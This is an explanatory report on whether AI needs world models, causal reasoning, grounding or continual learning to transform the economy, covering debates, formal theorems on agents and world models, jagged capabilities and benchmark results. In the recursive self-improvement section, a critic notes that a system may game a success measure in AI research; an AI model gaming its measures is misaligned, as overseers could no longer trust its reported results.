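# Does transformative economic impact require the capabilities critics say AI lacks?

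## The argument that AI lacks something the economy needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, answer customers' questions, draft legal documents and prove mathematical theorems. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict the next word across trillions of words of text and then practise tasks, with a reward for each success (reinforcement learning, or RL). Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much these systems will change the economy, and how soon. Forecasts range from a fraction of a percentage point of extra growth a year to an upheaval on the scale of the industrial revolution.

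One family of arguments for the low end starts from a weakness in the systems. Critics name an ability that people have and LLMs lack, such as learning on the job, and conclude that the large effects must wait until somebody builds it. This is the missing-ingredient argument. With X standing for the ability, it runs:

1. Current AI lacks X.
2. AI cannot transform the economy without X.
3. X will not arrive soon.
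4. So AI will not transform the economy soon.

Step 1 is the deficit premise and step 2 is the necessity premise. The conclusion depends on all three premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one. Researchers have studied step 1 extensively and can test it directly on a model, and forecasters often argue about step 3. Step 2 usually gets only a brief mention. This report examines step 2, which no experiment on a model can settle alone because it depends on what work requires and how the parts of an economy fit together.

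Refuting step 2 would not show that a transformation is close. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects gradual change, but his argument doesn't depend on AI lacking any ability. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Someone could hold that view even about a system with every ability on the critics' list.

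### Four candidates for X

The first capability critics say AI lacks is a world model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known sceptic of generative AI, thinks the technology is too flawed to be transformative, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). His June 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* defines a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation of the things in some part of the world. A database of people and their addresses counts, and so does the board inside a chess program, which the program updates after every move.

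Marcus used chess as his main test case. An LLM can play a respectable opening because its training text repeats the early moves many times. By the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, and the models of 2025 began to make illegal moves. His colleague Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 model to play illegally after as few as four moves. ChatGPT could correctly explain that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then make that move in a game. Marcus sees the same fault in business. When Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop, Claude announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

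Other researchers use "world model" more loosely. In a footnote, Marcus discusses a Google DeepMind definition, used in a theorem about general agents, in which a world model is a function that predicts an environment's next state from its current state and a chosen action. He doubts that such functions will suffice for general intelligence, though he allows that a broad enough definition of "state" might cover any sort of model. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* lists several definitions from the literature and finds no agreed one. Here a world model means an internal representation that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions, whether or not anyone can locate it in the system.

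The second candidate, causal reasoning, means working out what would happen if somebody changed something. Its best-known advocate is Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal diagrams. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, Pearl describes a ladder with three rungs: noticing what goes with what, predicting what an action will do, and imagining how things would have gone otherwise. He placed the machine learning of the time on the bottom rung. Suppose a shop's records show that customers with discount codes buy more. The shop can't tell from the records alone whether sending codes to everybody would raise sales, since it may have sent them to its keenest customers. Marcus also wants AI to have causal reasoning. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he puts his hopes for AI in science on combining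 the causal reasoning of the best scientists with modern computing power.

Grounding, the third, is a connection between words and the things they refer to, for example through perception or action. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in a 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU*, that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to imitate one of them well enough to chat with the other. When the other islander meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* reports a survey in which specialists split almost evenly on whether models trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

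The fourth is continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience on the job. Its most persistent advocate is Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. Developers mostly stop adjusting a model's weights (the numbers set in training) before release, so whatever a model learns while working with one customer is lost when the session ends, unless somebody writes it down. Patel compares this to a saxophone class in which one student tries to play, makes a mistake and leaves, and the teacher writes notes on what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thinks no set of notes would be good enough (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025).

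Pearl's argument is about intelligence, and Bender and Koller's is about meaning. Neither includes a premise about jobs or output, so anyone who cites them against large economic effects has to supply step 2 separately. Marcus asserts a link to business but doesn't work out how large the loss would be. Of the four critics, only Patel states the whole argument, so his version is the best one to test.

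### What counts as transformative

Whether step 2 is true depends heavily on what "transformative" means. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its effect, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes this definition and gives a stricter one of its own, which requires that unaided machines can perform every economically valuable task better than people.

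The stricter definition makes the necessity premise nearly true by definition, because a system that beats people at every valuable task must have whatever those tasks require, or a full equivalent. The premise is an interesting claim only when "transformative" is defined by an effect, without specifying which abilities produce it, as in Karnofsky's definition.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes general-purpose technologies, which raise productivity across many sectors, from the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which completely changed how people lived. Even general-purpose technologies often raise productivity noticeably only after many complementary inventions. In a 2025 research agenda, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal set the threshold for transformative AI at a sustained rise in productivity growth to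 at least three to five times its historical average. If productivity normally grows around 1 percent a year, roughly the recent American rate, that would mean growth of at least 3 to 5 percent a year.

Three sizes of effect are enough to compare most forecasts:

- A modest impact adds less than half a percentage point to yearly economic growth.
- A substantial impact leaves gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) about 8 percent higher within five years than it would otherwise have been, which takes roughly 1.5 extra points of growth a year.
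- An extreme impact means growth above 10 percent a year. At that rate an economy doubles in a little over seven years, against about 23 years at 3 percent.

Only the extreme size counts as transformative here, unless a source defines the word differently. This standard is demanding, but some economists consider effects that large. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes a scenario in which output growth rises towards the growth rate of computing power, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. Patel used a much lower benchmark in 2025, when he denied that the AI of the day, with no further progress, would do more for the economy than the internet had.

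### Bricken, Patel and the stalled-progress question

The clearest direct disagreement about whether these capabilities are necessary began on Patel's podcast in 2025, when he interviewed Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. Bricken said that even if AI progress stopped completely and the models were "really spiky" and had no general intelligence, he would still expect AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years, because the tasks are valuable and the data on them is easy enough to collect. He granted the critics steps 1 and 3 for the sake of argument and denied step 2.

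Patel replied on Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2025 that if progress stopped that day, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would go away. He drew largely on his own experience of spending perhaps a hundred hours building small LLM tools to rewrite transcripts, pick out clips to post and help draft essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, but was more bothered that the score never rose. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things about the audience and his tastes. The models' suggestions became useful after he had rewritten a few paragraphs himself, but the improvement was gone by the next session. Although Claude 4 Opus could technically rewrite his transcripts, he still paid a person to do it. He had a similar problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which would reverse a hard-won optimisation because its automatic summary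 of the earlier work had left out the reason for it. Patel thought such summaries would be even more brittle outside software, where less of the relevant knowledge is in text.

Bricken's forecast was about tasks and Patel's was about employment, so both could come true. Patel agreed that AI would automate many tasks but denied that the automated tasks would add up to an employee.

Patel's ceiling of 25 percent also allows a larger impact than it seems to. He later put the yearly wages of the world's knowledge workers in the tens of trillions of dollars. If the figure is $20 trillion to $30 trillion, a quarter of it is $5 trillion to $7.5 trillion, or about 4 to 6 percent of a world economy of around $120 trillion. This estimate is very rough, because Patel expects less than the ceiling and the saving becomes extra output only if the displaced people find equally productive work. But by this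 estimate, the upper end of a forecast he meant as pessimistic is fairly close to a substantial impact, and the forecast clearly excludes only an extreme one.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted most of this forecast but disputed the reason for it. He also doubted that massive white-collar automation would come without further progress. However, he thought that on most useful tasks AI was limited by something other than a lack of learning on the job. In autonomous software engineering, the models of mid-2025 could not match a person given three hours, usually because they were poor at acting independently or got confused. For the podcast chores, he thought that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) with a little RL would probably be enough, and that no company had yet packaged it as an easy feature. He attributed the remaining gap with human learners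 to differences of degree in how reliably a system can judge its own work and how much it learns from each example (sample efficiency).

Greenblatt's reply shows how easily evidence for a different claim can be mistaken for support for step 2. Today's AI may be unable to do most office work for some reason other than a lack of continual learning, in which case that inability doesn't show that continual learning is necessary.

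Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, also rejected the forecast. He wrote that models stuck at their 2025 level would still have a transformational impact, though he noted that "transformational" has no agreed meaning. He argued that companies spend years training a human employee but had put almost no comparable effort into adapting a model to one job, which made sense while a better model was always a few months away. If progress stalled, that effort would become worthwhile. Firms could train a narrow model for one role, give it tools, and have it pass unfamiliar cases to a supervisor as a junior employee does. Rohit Krishnan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asked whether the economy needs humanlike labour at all, or only a workflow that makes good use of the labour AI can supply.

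Neither side had much evidence in 2025. Patel was generalising from a very small firm, which is close to the worst case for adapting a model because the cost is spread over few people's work. Mowshowitz was predicting what firms would do in circumstances that had not occurred.

Patel (2025) hardened his position in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He described a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently, the next small task is different again, and nobody would recover the cost of a separate training pipeline for each. He concluded that a fixed set of skills could not automate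 even one whole job. He also called it "cope" to say that AI was spreading slowly only because every technology does. Firms hire people all the time, he argued, so they would buy trillions of dollars' worth of AI labour if it were really like human labour.

In the macrophage case, a custom model for one laboratory's slides is possible, but Patel claims it would not be worth the cost. Whether continual learning is necessary therefore depends on the cost of training such models, which would fall if AI systems ran the training pipelines themselves, as Greenblatt had suggested for the podcast.

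In 2026 Patel conceded part of the point in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimated that frontier models train on nearly a million times as many words as a person encounters before adulthood, but thought this mostly did not matter for automating common white-collar tasks. A developer pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so even extremely inefficient training can be profitable. He took AI companies' growing revenue as evidence that this was happening. He still thought the inefficiency mattered for jobs that involve unfamiliar problems every day, and he counted software engineering among them.

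A later Dwarkesh Podcast essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that brute-force training works only when a thousand copies of a system can attempt the same task in identical conditions and check the result. Nobody can rerun an election, a court case or the founding of a company a thousand times, so a system has to learn such work from scarce experience. The essay calls it an open empirical question whether enough training on repeatable tasks would carry over to the others. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, makes the more specific claim that AI systems that only pass written notes from one session to the next cannot perform whole jobs as competently as people.

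### Necessary for what?

Over those fourteen months, Patel made three claims that differed in scope. Continual learning might be necessary for a given task, such as editing his show to his taste. It might be necessary for most tasks or jobs. Or it might be necessary for transforming the economy. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the next. An ability could matter for most tasks without holding back a transformation, if the few tasks that don't require it have a large enough effect on the economy. It could also matter for only a few tasks and still prevent a transformation, if those tasks are weak links, meaning tasks essential to output.

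People who deny that these capabilities are necessary make the same jump. In *Myth: The disruption of labor requires artificial general intelligence*, the forecasting group RethinkX (2026) argues that narrow systems can do the valuable tasks one at a time, without a general mind having to exist first. Its main example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can and does nothing else. AlphaFold shows that one very valuable task needed no general competence. It is much weaker support for the group's forecast that by the 2040s machines will do virtually everything better and more cheaply than people, because that forecast also covers the awkward tasks between the narrow ones and the work of combining them.

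### How the premise can fail

A task may not need the capability that critics say AI lacks. In a small example, a chess player can get through an opening by following familiar sequences, without keeping track of the board. Mathematics is a much larger example. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, without that ability. Before that happened, many people would have called the ability essential.

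In other cases the task does need X, and something outside the model supplies it. Marcus complains that chatbots invent book titles because they keep no reliable record of which author wrote what, and he points out that the Library of Congress has such a record. A company can connect the model to it. An ordinary chess program can check whether an LLM's moves are legal. People can also fill the gap. RethinkX expects human operators to take over robots remotely whenever the onboard software cannot handle a situation. Each substitute has its own cost, though, and if it is a person, the saving in labour may be small.

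The last possibility is that AI does acquire X, often in a cruder form than the critics had in mind. Strictly, this leaves step 2 intact and refutes step 3, unless the critic had insisted on X at full human strength. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied to Patel's first essay by describing a model that is trained further every week, and later every day, on data that includes its own work. Something like this already exists for narrow purposes. The Dwarkesh Podcast reports that the Cursor Tab model, which suggests edits to programmers, learns continually from which suggestions they accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. But it learns the same thing for every user, whereas Patel wants a system that learns different things in different workplaces. Others expected that to come quickly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some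 evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems, and Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In August 2026, Patel was still describing it as a future development.

In 2025 Patel called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's capacity to learn could discover how to build that capacity. He changed his mind in November 2026 and now expects this to happen. He argues that AI research, like the parts of mathematics where AI has done best, has clear measures of success and many ideas left to combine, so systems that still lack human-like learning could automate it and then produce successors that learn as humans do. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

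Patel has not withdrawn his original complaint. His follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 is still a narrow intelligence that cannot be his video editor. So he now holds that the editor's job requires continual learning, but that starting the process that would transform the economy does not. His argument depends heavily on the claim that AI research has good measures of success. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answers, objected that most of the work is defining a measure that a system cannot game. Patel replied that several such measures already exist, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

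## A proof that general agents must contain a world model

Researchers argued about whether intelligent systems need world models long before LLMs existed. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that machines could produce every kind of intelligent behaviour by sensing and reacting, without an internal picture of their surroundings. If he was right, the necessity premise is false for world models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the question with a proof in *General agents contain world models*, concluding that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict how its environment responds to its actions. Among the other candidates for X, only causal reasoning has formal support of this kind, in an earlier proof by two of the same researchers.

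### What the theorem assumes

The proof concerns a much simplified world. It has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions, and each action in each state leads to the various next states with fixed probabilities. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A world model here means a list of estimates of every P that are accurate to within some margin.

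A goal is a sequence of n steps, each of which brings about some condition now, at the next moment or eventually. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either fix a faulty machine through a series of repairs that must each succeed, or find an engineer. To choose well, it has to weigh the chance that the repairs will work against the chance of finding an engineer.

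The agent can be imperfect, and its failure rate, δ, measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible robot would get the machine fixed or reported 80 percent of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 does so at least 72 percent of the time. The agent must stay within δ on every goal of up to n steps and always make the same choice in the same situation. The proof assumes nothing else about its design or training.

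Theorem 1 states that an outsider can then work out every P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time (P = 0.5) and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.75 with two-step goals, 0.25 with ten-step goals and 0.07 with 101-step goals. The two-step bound is useless, because a guess of 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5. Longer goals can also make up for a lack of skill. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, but if it keeps to that standard on goals of 1,001 steps, the bound is again about 0.07.

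### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that works 70 percent of the time, and an outsider wants to learn this figure from the robot's behaviour. The outsider gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can press button A and then get the lever to work at most k times in ten pulls, or press button B and then get the lever to work more than k times. Since the robot can't change how often the lever works, it does best by choosing the likelier alternative, and its first button press shows which one it chose.

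When k is 6, the chance of more than six successes is about 65 percent, so the robot presses B. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven successes is about 62 percent, so it presses A. The outsider can infer from the switch at seven out of ten that the lever works roughly 70 percent of the time. A robot with δ = 0.1 can pick the less likely alternative only when the two chances are within 10 percent of each other, which never happens here, so it has to switch at the same place.

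Each pull takes two steps of the goal, one to pull the lever and one to get the result, and the opening button press takes one. A goal with ten pulls therefore has 21 steps, and a goal with fifty pulls has 101. Longer goals give a more precise estimate because they allow more pulls. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the outsider recovers the whole world model without looking inside the agent.

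Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on a small, randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals about 100 steps long, the recovered probabilities were off by 0.16 on average for agents trained on 500 steps of experience, and by 0.03 for agents trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked as long as the agents did well on average. However, the researchers had built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can find an existing model, and only the proof supports the claim that a system trained another way must acquire one.

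### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound gives no information when n = 1, and Theorem 2 shows that no other method could do better. It concerns a myopic agent, one that is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action. Such an agent's choices put no limits on P, however many of these goals the outsider sets. Suppose the agent has two buttons and has to turn on a light. It needs to know only that the left button works more often, so it makes the same choice whether the buttons work 90 and 80 percent of the time or 2 and 1 percent of the time.

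This exception is important to the economic argument because task-by-task substitution turns long goals into short ones. A company that wants its machine repaired can have a person decide whether a repair is worth attempting, ask an AI system for one step at a time, and check each result before asking for the next. The system only pursues immediate goals, so it need not contain a world model. The company as a whole is pursuing a long goal, and if it does well at many such goals, the theorem's logic implies that there is a world model somewhere in the company. But that model can be in the head of the person who coordinates the steps, or in the software that does so.

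A critic who wants to use the theorem to support step 2 therefore has to add that companies won't divide the work this way, or that doing so costs too much. It probably does cost too much in some jobs, because a person who must choose every step and check every result may save very little time and may still need nearly all the knowledge the job required before. But the theorem has no bearing on that cost.

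Theorem 2 is also harder to apply to office work than it looks, because its result depends on what counts as an action. Drafting a letter is a single action to the manager who asked for it, but it involves thousands of word choices for the LLM. Many of the tasks companies delegate probably take between one and a hundred steps. The bound suggests that longer tasks require a more precise world model, with no point at which a system suddenly needs one.

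The variety of an agent's goals matters as well as their length. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an observer who starts out knowing nothing about an environment can learn about it from an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) for a single reward. The amount is the number of states multiplied by the logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits, just enough to record the right action in each state. An exact list of the transition probabilities would take infinitely many bits. The result covers only agents that have no memory and never act at random, but it suggests that a system could do one job optimally, even one with distant rewards, while containing only a small part of a full world model.

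A system also does not have to learn a model that somebody has already written down. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that explicit rules completely govern mathematics, formal logic and many puzzles. On this view, defining reasoning to include a world model confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs.

### Environments that change

Theorem 1 assumes that the rules of the environment stay fixed, whereas workplaces change. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that keeps performing well after a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of what influences what, and how strongly. If the agent falls only slightly short of the best possible performance, the errors in its causal model are proportionally small. The paper also proves the converse, that an accurate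 causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes.

The changes in question are interventions, such as somebody setting a quantity to a new value. For example, if a shop starts sending its discount codes to everybody, a sales forecast based on its old records can go wrong. Medical-imaging systems that do worse at a new hospital have a similar problem.

Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. Suppose the temperature and humidity in a warehouse always change together. An agent can learn what both will be after each of its actions and use that to plan for any goal, without knowing which drives the other. If somebody installs a dehumidifier, the agent needs that causal knowledge to predict whether lowering the humidity will also change the temperature.

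How strongly the proof supports the premise that transformative impact requires causal reasoning depends on how much the AI must adapt by itself. The proof covers an agent that knows what has changed and can respond well to every change in a very large set. A company can use a much less adaptable system if it retrains the system when conditions change, or uses it only where conditions are stable, and leaves the causal reasoning to its engineers. The company has to pay for this work each time, so the arrangement suits tasks that change slowly or that many customers share.

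Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, studied an agent that must discover which environment it is in. They proved that if two environments call for different actions at the same point, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must store information in its memory that distinguishes them. They tested this in a small game, ForkWorld, in which a corridor leads to a fork and the agent must reach the upper or lower end. In half of the games, the controls for up and down are swapped, which the agent can discover only by trying them.

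An agent without memory reached the right end only 19 percent of the time. Committing to an arm at random would have given it 50 percent, but it often failed to commit to either arm before time ran out. An agent that could see its last few steps succeeded 88 percent of the time. An agent without memory that was told whether the controls were swapped succeeded every time.

Of the capabilities critics say AI lacks, this result bears most directly on continual learning, but it gives only limited support to the claim that continual learning is required. The proof counts as memory anything the agent carries forward from its history, including a few remembered steps or a page of notes. The agent therefore needs some record of the past but not lasting changes to its weights, and it doesn't need even the record if someone outside the system supplies the missing fact. This doesn't refute Patel's claim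 that notes hold too little for most jobs, because ForkWorld has only one hidden fact to remember and an office has thousands.

### Agents that act at random or see only part of the world

The original theorem covers only agents that observe their whole environment and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes both conditions. Allowing random choice makes the recovered model less accurate. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 101-step goals, the error bound rises from about 0.07 to 0.12. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that made every choice by coin toss would do at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. The paper also shows that the agent can be less general than the original proof required. It needs to handle only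 goals with two alternatives, whereas the original proof used goals with enormous numbers of them.

The extension to partial observation proves less than it seems to. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which is odd for a result about agents that know how their environment works. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, whether or not the agent can recognise them, and have no deadline. After its opening bet, an agent can wander at random until it completes all the attempts by accident, so it only has to get the bet right. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the true probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. Most paid work involves incomplete information and a deadline, and the extended theorem gives least assurance in such settings.

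### Why the theorem also constrains the critics

The theorem does support the necessity premise for general competence, and critics of current AI can reasonably welcome some of its consequences. Richens and colleagues infer that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and that where nobody can learn such a model in advance, an agent will have to do some of its learning on the spot.

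However, the theorem implies that general competence requires a world model, so evidence of that competence is also evidence of a world model. A critic who accepts this and then sees a system succeed at long and varied tasks can't keep claiming that the system has no world model. The critic would have to show that the tasks weren't really varied, that people connected the steps, or that critics had always meant something more demanding by "world model".

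This weakens the deficit premise as a separate reason to expect failure. Much of the evidence for it consists of failures, such as the illegal chess moves that Marcus collected, which are good evidence that the models of 2025 had no reliable model of chess. But those moves were already failures at a long task, so inferring a missing world model from them adds little to a forecast of further failures. By contrast, if researchers could look inside a system and establish that it lacked information about some part of its environment, the theorem would let them predict failures at long goals that nobody had yet tried.

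### How much of a model?

No real system stays within a fixed failure rate on goals of every length. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that any agent that is less than optimal and chooses by its present state alone will exceed any given failure rate on some sufficiently long goal. Small disadvantages compound, so an agent that is 1 percent less likely than the best agent to get each step right will complete a 100-step goal about 37 percent as often, and a 500-step goal less than 1 percent as often.

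Lu and colleagues replaced the general guarantee with a local one, under which an agent must have an accurate model only of the transitions it handles well. In a maze with 625 positions, they put a key and a door at places where the agent had passed their test, and it fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the best route. When they put a pen and paper at places where it had failed the test, it often got stuck in loops. They suggest that many practical tasks similarly depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website. If so, a system can do valuable work with an accurate model of those steps and a poor one of nearly everything else. For the same reason, its success isn't evidence that it understands anything beyond them.

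The theorem's guarantee is also weak for rare events. With δ = 0.1 and 101-step goals, the original error bound for a transition that happens once in a hundred times is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard. This is a serious gap in work where rare events cause most of the damage.

The theorem also guarantees less than Marcus's persistent, stable and updatable representation. An outsider could extract the information from the agent's policy by asking enough questions, but Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the agent might not use it to plan, even though the conference version (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) has the stronger title *General agents need world models*. The proof doesn't cover updating either, since it assumes that the environment never changes.

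Part of the remaining disagreement is therefore about words. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that even a policy can count as an implicit model. LLMs have world models of some kind by that standard, though they may not by Marcus's. The practical difference is in maintenance. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the world models of current AI agents as fragments spread across weights, prompts, databases, tools and controlling code, which makes them hard to inspect and correct. A company that changes its refund policy can correct a database entry in a minute, but it can't easily find whatever the model's weights encode about refunds.

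Some of those fragments can be explicit, though, because the agent can write them itself. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) reports that LLM agents can largely solve ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, by building small programs outside the LLM that simulate each game. These programs persist, and the agent can rewrite them when a prediction turns out wrong, which is fairly close to what Marcus asks for. But the paper cautions that these puzzles mostly reward finding the rules of a game, which is a different skill from keeping track of a changing world. It gives the example of Minecraft, where agents that act on video can recall what a visited place looks like but don't build the map they would need to find their way back.

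## The uneven abilities of AI systems, 2023 to 2026

Richens and colleagues' theorem covers agents that do well at every goal up to a certain length. No AI system has had abilities that even. LLMs do some hard tasks far better than people and fail at others that look similar or easier, a pattern known as a jagged profile. Their achievements therefore show what AI can do without general competence.

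### The consultants' experiment

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of a "jagged technological frontier" in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The paper reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7 percent of the firm's non-managerial consulting staff. Each consultant first did a task without AI to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, to use GPT-4 (OpenAI's strongest model at the time), or to use GPT-4 after some training in how to instruct it. Good results counted towards the consultants' bonuses.

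About half of the consultants had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. On a ten-point scale, graders gave consultants without AI an average of 4.4, those with GPT-4 5.7 and those with GPT-4 and training 5.9. The consultants with AI finished 12 percent more tasks and worked 25 percent faster. Those who had done worst on the baseline task gained the most.

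The other half had to say which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the right answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5 percent chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 percent of those who used GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who used GPT-4 and also received training. The consultants with AI finished sooner, and their recommendations were rated more coherent even though more of them were wrong.

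The researchers designed the brand task to be one GPT-4 would fail and tested it beforehand, so the result shows that such tasks existed but not how common they were. Some of the loss came from consultants trusting answers they should have checked. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 many times, so the experiment doesn't show which tasks AI fails at now. Its more durable finding is that experienced professionals couldn't tell by looking at a familiar task whether AI would help them with it.

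*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), by the economist Joshua Gans, explains why a model that is very good on average can still be difficult to use productively. Its failures are local and hard to foresee, because a small change in the wording, length or format of a request can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The user therefore has to check everything or accept errors in unknown places.

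### Strengths and failures in late 2026

AI's most striking strengths are in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, by showing that the standard equations for flowing fluids can break down in a finite time. AI also settled the "dying percolation conjecture", which concerns random networks at the point where an infinite connected cluster becomes possible. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) cites both results and adds that people with no formal mathematical expertise prompted some of the AI systems that have solved open problems. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* describes ten more results, whose proofs OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra converted into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step.

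Chandra and colleagues tested AI on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics whose answers nobody could guess or look up. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 without hints, at an average cost of under $3 each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. The physicists at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in their own solutions. One problem required adapting equations for a five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions and solving them numerically, which took one of the physicists who did the original calculation about a day.

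ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games. It gives players no instructions, so they have to discover both the rules and the aim. People can solve every game. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50 percent, according to Research & Development World. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. It scored 99.9 percent when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. With that software, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

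Finding out how and when to vote is far easier than any of this, yet chatbots often got it wrong before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) draws on 151,872 answers from seven AI products. Among October's answers about voting logistics, 13.9 percent were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. These figures come from an NPR report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Claude was wrong or out of date on one voting question in three, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were too late. Anthropic replied that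 some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit found that Claude's website gave similar answers.

How often chatbots make errors depends on what counts as an error. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, rated 29 percent of answers to general questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but only 12 percent as potentially misleading. Two of the answers, both from Meta's Muse Spark, gave the wrong date for Election Day.

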